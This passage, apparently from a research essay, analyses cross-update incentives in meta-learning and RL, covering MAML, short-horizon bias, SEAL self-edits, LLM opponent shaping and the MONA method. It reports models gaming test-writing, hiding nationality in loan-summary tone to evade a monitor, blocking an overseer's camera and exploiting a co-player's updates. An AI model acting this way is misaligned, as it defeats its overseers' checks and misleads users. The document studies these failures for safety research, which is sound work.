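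Truncation saves memory and time, and it also avoids a numerical problem. If each bracket enlarges the gradient by a tenth, a hundred of them enlarge it almost 14,000 times, and if each shrinks it by a tenth, almost nothing is left. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), which trains neural networks to serve as optimisers, gives this as the reason its field has turned to estimators that take no derivatives. These estimators perturb the optimiser's parameters at random and measure how the loss changes. The paper uses one called PES, which works through a long run in short segments and carries a record of earlier perturbations from one segment to the next. Its estimates are unbiased, so on average they equal the gradient over the full run. An estimator described as "truncated" can therefore still reward effects far beyond the length of a segment.

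### A stop-gradient in the wrong place

An original example with a single parameter, θ, shows what remains after first-order MAML truncates the gradient. Let the loss on A be θ²/2 and the step size be 0.5, so that one update halves the parameter to θ' = 0.5θ. Let the loss on B be (θ' − 1)²/2, which is lowest when θ' = 1.

| What the outer loop follows | Slope | Where θ settles |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAML | 0.5 × (0.5θ − 1) | 2 |
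| First-order MAML | 0.5θ − 1 | 2 |
| Loss on B before the update | θ − 1 | 1 |

Full MAML settles at θ = 2 so that the update moves the parameter to 1. This is a simple example of a cross-update incentive. Before the update, the model has a loss of 0.5 on B, although θ = 1 would give a loss of 0. Training puts the parameter past the target by exactly the amount the update will subtract. If the update were a developer's correction, the model would have been trained to end up where it would have been without one.

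First-order MAML also settles at 2, because it still computes the loss after the update. The stop-gradient changes only how fast θ gets there. With an outer step size of 0.1, full MAML closes 2.5% of the remaining distance to 2 at each outer step, and first-order MAML closes 5%. θ settles at 1 only if the loss is computed before the update.

A stop-gradient on the update worked for a co-player because the co-player's new parameters are φ + Δφ, and the learner's θ affects them only through Δφ. Here the new parameters are θ' = θ + Δθ, so a stop-gradient on Δθ still lets the gradient flow through the θ term. A stop-gradient on all of θ' would make the gradient zero, because θ affects the loss only through θ'. The designer therefore has to change where the algorithm computes the loss.

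With a longer sequence of three halvings, the parameter ends at θ/8, so training settles at θ = 8. Truncation only rescales the gradient, so training settles there no matter how many of the three updates, if any, the gradient follows. The size of the overshoot depends on the number of updates before scoring.

With several tasks, dropping the derivative can also change where training settles, and not always in the direction a designer would want. Suppose half the tasks are as above, and in the other half the update leaves θ alone and the best value is again 1. Full MAML settles at 1.2 and first-order MAML at 1.33. Moving θ has only half as much effect on the outcome in the first kind of task, so full MAML gives that task less weight. First-order MAML ignores this difference and settles further above 1.

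Researchers who truncate usually want to know how closely the truncated gradient approximates the exact one. *DRILL* (2026), which trains a model of an environment for how much it improves a policy, describes a test on problems small enough to differentiate through all 20 inner steps. The test measures the cosine similarity between the exact gradient and gradients truncated at depths one to five. A similarity of 1 means that two gradients point the same way. A high similarity would be a bad result for someone who wants truncation to block the incentive. In the one-task example, the similarity is 1 and the overshoot is the same at every depth.

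A stop-gradient on the update step removes the incentive when what is being trained, such as a learning rate or the contents of a training batch, affects later performance only through that step. When what is being trained persists through the update, as the model's own weights do, dropping the derivative of the update may change the path of training without removing the incentive.

### What ordinary gradient descent does between batches

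Ordinary training already computes every loss at the current parameters, but it still contains a weak version of the MAML term. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman showed this in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) while trying to explain why their very simple method, Reptile, works. Reptile picks a task, trains on it for k steps, and moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result. It uses no separate set B and no second derivatives.

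Their explanation starts with two successive batches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step on the first and then computes the gradient on the second at the new parameters. Write ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ for the gradients of the two batches at the starting point. For a small step size, the second gradient is then approximately

g₂ ≈ ḡ₂ − αH₂ḡ₁

If the two batches are equally likely to come in either order, the average of H₂ḡ₁ is half the gradient of the product ḡ₁ · ḡ₂. That product is positive when a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other. Because of the minus sign, following g₂ downhill pushes the parameters towards values where a step on one batch lowers the other's loss by more.

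The three methods give this agreement term different weights, shown here relative to the weight of the ordinary gradient:

| Method | Relative weight, k batches | With k = 5 and α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAML | 2(k − 1)α | 0.08 |
| First-order MAML | (k − 1)α | 0.04 |
| Reptile | (k − 1)α/2 | 0.02 |

First-order MAML keeps half of the term that full MAML has, and the example above is a special case of this. Reptile's direction is the total movement over k SGD steps, so its row also describes ordinary training on those batches.

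An example with two batches shows the size of the effect. One batch has loss θ²/2 and the other has loss 3(θ − 1)²/2. The sum of the two is lowest at θ = 0.75, where the gradients are equal and opposite. Suppose training repeatedly takes a pair of gradient steps, one on each batch, in random order. The parameter at the end of each pair averages 0.770 with a step size of 0.1, and 0.752 with a step size of 0.01. Both averages are slightly above the minimum, at points where the gradients oppose each other a little less.

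So gradient descent has a slight bias that depends on the effect of its next step. Nichol and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why networks with ordinary training are often easy to fine-tune. It is also a small exception to Demski's argument in *Partial Agency* that supervised learning optimises only the quality of each prediction. The exception is small because the batches in the analysis don't depend on what the model does, so the term doesn't reward outputs that change later data, win over a grader or weaken a coming update. Those are the effects that worry people about cross-update incentives. The term also shrinks with the learning rate, and the approximation holds only while αk is small.

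Gradient agreement isn't always benign, however. When both batches come from one task, it usually means the model has learned something general. But in the θ = 2 example, the two gradients are θ and θ − 1, which have opposite signs between 0 and 1 and the same sign above 1, so the parameter reaches agreement by overshooting.

Two experiments from the same paper are relevant to where to truncate the gradient. In one, Nichol and colleagues ran four inner steps on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and tried different combinations of the four gradients as the outer update. Using only the first gradient, computed before any update, was quite ineffective at producing a network that learned new characters quickly. Combinations that included later gradients did better and improved as the number of batches grew. None of these combinations differentiated through an update,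 so the results depended on where the algorithm computed the gradients.

The other experiment used sine waves of random height and phase. Their average is zero everywhere, so a network trained on the average loss learns to output zero. Networks trained with MAML or Reptile also output roughly zero at first, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a particular wave, they reproduced that wave closely, even away from those points. Two models can therefore behave almost identically before an update even if only one of them was trained to perform well after it.

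### Early measurements of the cost

The accuracy figures for MAML are often cited as evidence that dropping the second derivatives costs next to nothing. Finn and colleagues tested both versions on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and Nichol and colleagues later ran the first-order version on Omniglot with the original code and settings:

| Test | Full MAML | First-order MAML |
|---|---|---|
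| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example of each | 48.70% | 48.07% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples of each | 63.11% | 63.15% |
| Omniglot, 5 classes, 1 example of each | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example of each | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples of each | 98.9% | 97.9% |

The Mini-ImageNet differences are well inside the margins of error. But on the hardest Omniglot test, truncating the gradient more than doubles the error rate, from 4.2% to 10.6%.

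Finn and colleagues were surprised that dropping the second derivatives hurt performance so little, and concluded that most of MAML's benefit comes from taking the gradient at the updated parameters. They also noted that networks like theirs are close to linear over short distances, which would make the second derivatives small. Both explanations imply that the table measures the performance lost by approximating the gradient rather than by removing the incentive, because first-order MAML still trains for performance after the update.

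The fine-tuning baseline in the same Mini-ImageNet comparison is a better guide to how much performance is lost without the incentive. This network was trained conventionally, then trained further on the new examples. It reached 28.86% accuracy with one example of each class and 49.79% with five, which is 19 and 13 points below first-order MAML. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper with a different set-up, so the incentive doesn't account for the whole difference. In simulated locomotion, Finn and colleagues found that conventional pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters.

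### Short horizons and small steps

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues analysed a drawback of scoring a learner too early. They studied algorithms that tune the learning rate by gradient descent. Such an algorithm has to simulate training thousands of times, so it can look only perhaps a hundred updates ahead, although the real run may last many thousands. They found that this short horizon leads the algorithm to choose learning rates that are far too small.

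The reason is easiest to see with two parameters. In this original illustration, the loss is steep in one direction, with curvature 1, and shallow in the other, with curvature 0.01. The steep direction starts with a loss of 0.5 and has random noise of variance 1 in the position of its minimum. The shallow one starts with a loss of 2 and has no noise. A large learning rate keeps the steep parameter bouncing around, while a small one calms it but barely moves the shallow parameter. The expected loss, leaving out the part that no learning rate can remove, is:

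| Learning rate | After 10 updates | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 0.50 |

An algorithm that looks ten updates ahead picks 0.1, and after 300 updates it has more than twice the loss.

Wu and colleagues did this with a thousand dimensions. They compared a greedy schedule, which chose the learning rate and momentum that gave the lowest loss one update later, with a schedule optimised for the loss after 250 updates. The greedy schedule finished with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best fixed setting, while the optimised schedule finished with 4.25. The optimised schedule made almost no progress in the steep directions at first. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 updates while the shallow directions improved, then reduced it.

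They found the same pattern in a small network that classified handwritten digits. After 20,000 updates, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a learning-rate schedule tuned for the best result after 100 updates than with one tuned for 20,000. Differences in classification error were smaller, but a schedule tuned for 1,000 updates still gave noticeably worse test results than those tuned for longer horizons. When the algorithm adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five updates ahead, the rate soon fell so low that learning became very slow. Using a single batch throughout the lookahead removed the noise, but it made the chosen rates too large and training unstable.

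The bias disappears if the gradients have no noise or if the loss is equally steep in every direction. It also doesn't apply to few-shot learning, the setting of the MAML experiments, where the model only ever gets a handful of updates. Wu and colleagues suggested that large batches or better-conditioned optimisers might reduce the bias in ordinary training.

Unlike the stop-gradient in first-order MAML, a short horizon changes what training rewards, and that change causes these losses. A designer can make the model itself myopic without them. Training can update the model's parameters to reduce the present loss while a person picks the learning rate from the results of whole runs, and in these experiments a hand-tuned fixed rate comfortably beat the short-horizon algorithms. Choosing the rate this way is itself a weak outer loop, however, and population-based training is a stronger, automated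 version.

In more recent work, researchers training learned optimisers still have to choose a horizon, the length of each practice run. According to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, they mostly either pick it at random on a logarithmic scale or start with short runs and gradually lengthen them. Introducing very long runs too early can make training unstable.

### What current systems gain by optimising across updates

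In 2017, MAML was applied to small image classifiers. By 2025, researchers were training language models to perform well after updates, and some of the gains were large.

The clearest comparison comes from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their language model goes on training while it reads. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 or so tokens (words or pieces of words), and it retains older text by changing its weights. After every thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step on how well it predicted them. The question is how to train the starting weights W₀. Writing ℓ_t for the loss on token t, and W_{t−1} for the weights after the model has trained on everything before that token, there are two candidates:

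- Across updates: the average of ℓ_t(W_{t−1})
- Naive: the average of ℓ_t(W₀)

This is the choice between θ = 2 and θ = 1 from the earlier example. In a toy model with no attention and one update per token, updating from naively trained weights did only slightly better than not updating. With weights trained across updates, the same procedure did almost as well as a model with full attention, which can use every earlier token.

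The full-size version had 3 billion parameters. As texts grew to 128,000 tokens, it kept its small advantage over full attention in predicting the next token, while other methods that use constant computation per token fell behind. It was also 2.7 times faster than full attention at that length. However, the weights retained only the gist of the text. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a text of 128,000 tokens, the model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention and 7% for a model with the same short attention window and no updates.

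A text of that length involves about 128 updates, so training credits the starting weights for predictions made more than a hundred updates later. That incentive is fairly innocuous here because the text comes from a dataset, which the model cannot influence. But when the model generates text, it also trains on its own output once that output fills a batch. The published training doesn't reward it for writing text that steers its next update, but reinforcement learning with a return longer than one batch would.

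SEAL, where the model writes its own training data, does reward that kind of steering. Its gain on questions about a passage overstates the reward's contribution, because the baseline model had trained only on the passage. When the model also trained on data it had written without reinforcement learning, it reached 39.7% accuracy. Rewarding it for the effect of the update raised this to 47.0%. Training on data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. When Zweiger and colleagues combined data for 200 passages in one training run, the reward added less, raising accuracy from 41.0% to 43.8%. The large improvement on visual puzzles was measured on eight test tasks, which they had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

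SEAL's reward measures the effect of exactly one update, which may help explain why accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as Zweiger and colleagues applied successive self-edits. An edit that damages old knowledge loses no reward as long as the model answers questions about the current passage well. The researchers propose penalising such damage, which would make training account for effects over a longer span of updates. The reward is already slow to compute, since testing each edit means fine-tuning and evaluating a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

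*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system tries to modify itself so that its future version performs better. In principle, that could include collecting new data or rewriting the software around the model, but the experiments, like SEAL's, only cover training data and settings. With these broader edits, a reward for performance after the update would apply to nearly any change a system can make to itself.

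In the third case, the incentive arises in the learning rule. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual hand-written loss with a neural network, the meta-network. It determines the updates for many agents, which learn in parallel, each in its own environment. The algorithm estimates how well the agents perform and differentiates back through their updates to improve the meta-network. The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then used it to train agents in two new sets of environments. Across several benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or matched the best hand-designed ones, and they improved as the researchers added environments.

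A meta-network affects performance only through the agents' updates, so a stop-gradient on those updates would remove its training signal. Optimising across updates also makes the agents harder to check. With an ordinary algorithm, a reviewer can read the loss and see which rewards it credits to an action, but a discovered rule is a network trained to make agents perform well later. Oh and colleagues found that the agents' learned predictions carried information about large future rewards and about how random the agent's own future policy would be. A reviewer who found a one-step return in the agent's code would therefore still not know how far into the future the rule accounts for rewards.

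These methods take a lot of computing power, so smaller laboratories shorten the horizon to reduce it. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows the same discovery procedure with 32 small agents. It replaces each agent after 100,000 to 1 million steps of experience, compared with 20 million to 200 million in the original, and gives budget as the main reason. The whole discovery run used about 225 million steps, against some 34 billion for Disco57. *GREMLIN* expected its simpler games to need less experience but did not establish that agents finished learning within their lifetimes. If they did not, the rule had little chance to learn what helps late in training, and short-horizon bias is a concern.

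### The myopia gap

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) also measures how much a correctly placed stop-gradient hurts a language model's performance, though this stop-gradient acts within a single text and not between updates. When a language model processes a text, it computes internal values at each token, which it can use at later tokens. Ordinary training sends the gradient of each later prediction back into those earlier values. The model may therefore learn to compute something at one token that is useless there but helps later, which the paper calls pre-caching. Under the alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps with the present token happens to help later as well.

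They trained models with a stop-gradient on the earlier values to separate the two. The model could still use these values when processing later tokens, but gradients from the later losses did not flow back through them. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between such a model and an ordinary one.

They first built a task that requires pre-caching. The model receives a stream of random numbers and usually has to return the current one, but occasionally it must take the sine of a multiple of each of the previous ten numbers and return the sum. This is easy if the model computes one sine at each position, but computing all ten at once is hard for a small network. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. The ordinary model learned to prepare for the sum even when it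 was required 1% of the time.

On natural text the gap was much smaller. Wu, Morris and Levine trained a model with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters from scratch:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Stop-gradient on earlier values | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary model. It kept 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text. It beat the ordinary model on the first few tokens of a sequence, where there is little earlier text to use, and fell behind after that.

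A designer who cuts the gradient only at updates would avoid this drawback, because the parameters stay fixed while the model reads a text, so the gradient within the text can stay intact. The result matters more for the strictest myopic objectives, which credit each step only with its own reward.

In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Wu, Morris and Levine found that pre-caching became more important as the models grew, which is discouraging. The result is hard to extrapolate for two reasons. The models had already been trained normally before the stop-gradient was added, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of undoing habits that a model trained myopically from the start would never have formed. Every training sequence was also only 64 tokens long, so there were few later tokens to prepare for.

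## Ending the return where an update falls: myopic objectives

As the daily game showed, a stop-gradient does not constrain a policy-gradient method. The reason lies in how the method estimates the slope of the expected return:

∇J ≈ G × ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and G is the return credited to that action. The only derivative here is that of the model's own probabilities. G is a plain number by the time the algorithm uses it, so a stop-gradient on G, or on anything that produced it, leaves the update exactly as it was. The designer controls the incentive by choosing which rewards go into G.

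Suppose a model chooses between two actions shortly before a co-player's update. Action A earns 1 before the update and 0 after it. Action B earns 0 before the update and 3 after it, because the co-player learns from B to be more generous.

| Return | Credit for A | Credit for B | Average push on the probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both rewards | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Ends at the update | 1 | 0 | −1 |

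This calculation doesn't depend on why the 3 points arrived, so the result would be the same if the co-player were a person or a model whose parameters are hidden behind an interface.

Many policy-gradient algorithms also train a value function, which estimates future reward, and use its estimate in place of rewards they have not yet collected. If the designer stops collecting rewards at the update but adds a value estimate for the rewards after it, B's credit can return to 3. To prevent this, the code has to treat the update as the end of the episode and set the remaining value to zero.

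### What a return across updates teaches a language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* trained a small language model on a return of this kind. Both players were Gemma 2 models with about 2 billion parameters, and each made a move by producing a single token. Both trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. One player, a naive learner, updated after each 20-round episode to raise its return for that episode alone. The other player, the shaper, updated only after a trial of five episodes, and its return was the undiscounted sum of its rewards over all 100 rounds. The naive learner's fifth update came after the last reward, so four of its updates fell inside the shaper's return.

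The method, ShapeLLM, does not differentiate through the naive learner's update or need access to the learner's parameters or learning rule. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome in the trial. In the baseline, two naive learners played each other, so every return ended at an update.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
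| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The figures are average rewards per round after training. In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0, while mutual defection gives each player 1. A score of 3.96 means that the shaper defected almost every round against an opponent that almost always cooperated, even though the opponent could have got 1 by defecting. The training curves suggest that the shaper achieved this by cutting its own cooperation sharply at first, then holding it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally lowering it slowly. By the end, the opponent probably defected too rarely for its policy gradient to reflect the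 higher reward from defecting.

The same kind of return led to coordination in the stag hunt, where two hunters get 4 each if they both go for the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs. With a shaper, both players nearly always hunted the stag. In the game with the bonus, where the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate and cooperated in return.

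One experiment tested whether the shaper did this only because it had more information, by giving a naive learner a count of the outcomes so far in its episode. That learner still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and scored near zero in matching pennies. In chicken it averaged 2.60, but that advantage came from the opponent's starting habits. It scored 1.00 against an opponent with different starting habits, while shapers scored close to 3 against every opponent they trained with.

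This test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the return, because the extra information disappeared at the end of each episode, whereas the shaper kept its information for the whole trial. A cleaner comparison would keep the shaper's memory intact and end its return at each of the opponent's updates. The experiments also cover only one small model, and each move is a single token, which rules out persuasion and negotiation.

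The shaper's return ended exactly when the shaper itself was updated, so someone who checked only that no reward crossed an update to the model in training would have approved this design. But the return has to end at whichever update comes first, whether to the model, a co-player or a reward model.

Long returns also made training harder. The shaper's value function had to predict returns ranging from a whole trial's total reward to a single reward, and at first its errors dominated the training signal. Some shapers learned to make illegal moves, apparently because this made the return easier to predict. The experimenters had to give the value function's errors less weight to stabilise training.

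### Choosing the rewards that count

Any discount factor above zero gives later reward some weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12%, so training favours giving up 1 point now for anything above about 8.2 points then. Discounting therefore weakens the incentive to influence a later update, but a large enough gain will still outweigh the immediate loss. With Q-learning, even γ = 0 may not remove the incentive, because the stored estimates can reintroduce later reward.

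Ending the return at the update gives up less, because the model can still learn any plan that earns its reward before the update, such as retaliating against a defector later in the same episode. However, this works only if episode boundaries coincide with updates. If a co-player updates on its own schedule, an ordinary episodic return can unintentionally span one of its updates.

Demski, whose *Partial Agency* argued that supervised learning is already myopic, later proposed a general form that covers all of these choices. Each decision n has its own weight w(n, i) on each reward i, and the credit for the decision is the weighted sum of the rewards. The table shows the weights for the first of four decisions when an update falls between the second and third rewards:

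| Objective | Weights on rewards 1 to 4 | Total weight after the update |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Return ends at the update | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Window of three rewards | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Whole run | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

To keep reward that comes after an update out of an action's credit, the designer has to set w(n, i) to zero whenever an update falls between decision n and reward i. A short fixed window does not do this by itself, because the window for a decision made just before an update will still include rewards that come after it.

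In Demski's terms, an objective is myopic if its decisions weight the rewards so differently that no single set of weights fits them all. When the return ends at the update, decision 1 gives reward 3 no weight, but decision 3 gives it full weight. A sacrifice at decision 1 may therefore be worthwhile under decision 3's weights, but training provides no incentive to make it. Demski adds that this holds only if the decisions don't bargain with each other, since bargaining would recover the gains that the cutoff is meant to forgo.

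He also distinguishes remembering the past from looking ahead. A model can remember what happened before an update and respond to it, yet get no credit for rewards after the next one. The designer can therefore end the return at an update without wiping the model's memory.

The weights don't restrict how an action earns the reward it gets credit for. In Demski's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a model forecasts a bank run and the forecast causes the run. The forecast is then accurate and scores well on that same step, so even training with γ = 0 reinforces it.

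### Replacing lost foresight with approval

Training a model only on immediate reward gives it no incentive to learn steps that are rewarded later. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an overseer supply the missing foresight. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high return from a strategy its designer would not want, and that return depends on at least two of the strategy's steps in combination.

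Instead of the whole return, MONA chooses the action a in state s that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues collect ordinary episodes, split each into episodes of a single step, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard policy-gradient update.

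In the earlier example, A earns 1 at once and B earns 3 later. If the overseer expects B to earn the 3 points by means it accepts, it gives B an approval of 3, and training favours B. If the 3 points depend on a trick that the overseer doesn't foresee, B gets no approval and training favours A. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick, because it gives no extra approval to a plan whose benefit it can't see.

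Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the model no incentive to control later states or rewards. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. A decision creates a control incentive on a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that quantity, to a reward that the decision gets credit for. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the state, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward, so the model has a control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, the chain ends at the current step's r^I and r^A, so the model has a control incentive only on the current state and those two rewards.

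The diagram can also include a co-player that learns. Suppose the action changes the co-player's updated parameters φ', and these change the next reward. Under MONA, the action gets no credit for that reward, so the path through φ' does not reach the action's objective. The argument fails if anything after the action affects its approval, because that restores an arrow from later states to r^A.

The proof concerns the objective, and Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee how a trained model will behave. A model may set up a hack by accident, because the set-up happens to earn a high reward on its own step, and then exploit it one step at a time. They also prove that good approval can make up for the short horizon. If the approval is the expected return from continuing with an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If it is the expected return from continuing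 with the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy. But "best" is measured by the reward as written, so if that reward has a loophole, this ideal approval would include the gains from exploiting it.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where hacking increases reward. Both methods used the same rewards and approval, and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

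In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned up to 1 point for passing the tests and lost 0.002 points per character. This penalty was typically 0.2 to 1 point, so tests that very short code could pass were valuable.

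After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing tests that incorrect code could pass. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote code that returned a constant. Its measured return was higher than MONA's, but its code did much worse on tests it hadn't written. The pattern appeared across ten training runs of each method.

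MONA's approval did not reward varied tests, since a correct but trivial test scored as well as a demanding one. The MONA model's better tests presumably came from habits it had before training, which training did not discourage. That is weaker protection than an approval that favours good tests.

In the second setting, the model made a loan decision in two steps. It first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

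MONA reached roughly 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning went higher, and the monitor rarely flagged either. When the experimenters swapped only the nationality in the application, the ordinary model's reward fell steeply, which shows that it was using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants and doubtfully for English ones, and then to rely on that tone at the second step. MONA's reward barely changed after the swap.

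The monitor turned out not to be the reason the model encoded nationality in the tone. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still did it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The approval came from a policy that solved the task as intended, so the overseer was close to perfect.

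Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. It did what the designer wanted when it looked one step ahead, but blocked the camera more often the further ahead it looked. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking started only when the agent looked further ahead, but a designer would not normally know how long the shortest hack is. They also applied MONA to an agent that already hacked every time. Training stopped the hacking, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

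The final figures for the neural-network version appear in Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, who took them from the original data release:

| Training | Hacks | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with near-perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The bottom row shows Heath's extension. He replaced the near-perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to a hack. Approval was the first prediction minus the second. The run in the table was the best of several and trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, as Heath points out, so the zero is weak evidence about whether learned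 approval is safe. Most of his settings also had only one training run. He thinks the low rate of intended behaviour reflects too little training, though weak classifiers may also have contributed.

MONA can work even when the approval is imperfect. In the coding and loan tasks, the approval came from a language model that checked only a narrow criterion, and MONA still produced capable models that didn't hack. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking, although noisier approval required a longer horizon.

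### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer can often judge an action better after seeing how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tested a mild form of outcome-based approval in the loan task. After the model wrote its summary, a frozen copy of a language model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. Because the copy was frozen, the trained model could not coordinate with its own later self. The hacking still returned, as the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen model towards the answer that fitted the applicant's nationality.

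They rank ways of producing approval by how much the real outcome enters into it, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | It rejects good plans that it could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the model carries on | It approves of actions that only look useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a high reward and doesn't mention the hack behind it |
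| Finishes the task itself and scores the result | The model nudges it into completing a hack |
| Lets the model finish in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator come back |
| Watches the real outcome and scores that | Training is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. All six methods leave the model with an incentive to win approval it doesn't deserve, because it still has a reason to control r^A. A chatbot that flatters its user gets the approval within a single reply. In the coding task, the model could write code that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent either of these. It relies on single steps being easier to judge than long plans, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough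 for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

### Short steps and later updates

MONA limits optimization across steps, while a cross-update incentive depends on optimization across learning updates. With a one-step horizon and approval fixed before any update, the objective blocks both kinds of optimization. It also blocks a good deal of behavior unrelated to updates, such as the camera hack and the coded loan summaries, which both happen within a single episode and need no learning between steps.

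A step-limited objective can still create a cross-update incentive in several ways. If a designer treats a week of autonomous work as one step, co-players may retrain many times before the reward arrives. A model that trains on text as it reads or writes, like the one Tandon and colleagues built, may update itself during a step. The overseer may also wait for results that come in after an update, or approve of an action because of what a co-player will learn from it, like the supervisor in Carlsmith's game who rewards a gift in advance.

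Longer horizons bring the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that adds up the next few rewards and then adds the approval at the end. Unlike discounting, this gives no weight to rewards beyond the horizon, but a ten-step horizon still includes rewards that come after an update five steps away. Looking further ahead doesn't always earn an agent more reward, either. In one small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

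No published experiment has tested whether MONA stops a model from shaping a co-player's updates. The closest was an auction game between two learning agents, which Farquhar and colleagues report as inconclusive. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, with the agents taking turns to win for a penny, and MONA to produce competitive bidding. The ordinary agents experimented with collusion, and sometimes used the size of a tiny opening bid to signal how much they could afford. But they always drifted back to competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

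### The dispute over cost

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out the main case against myopic training in 2020, and Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, replied. Ngo objects that someone still has to work out which actions lead to good results, and that myopic training moves this job from the model to the supervisor. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, only had to recognise a won game, but myopic training would have required them to know how good each move was in advance. With ordinary training, a supervisor who isn't sure about an email can give it no reward, wait for the reply, and base the reward on that instead.

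Ngo also argued that the supervisor gets little safety in exchange. For any approval function M, there is an ordinary reward function with the same best policy:

R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) − γ max M(s', a')

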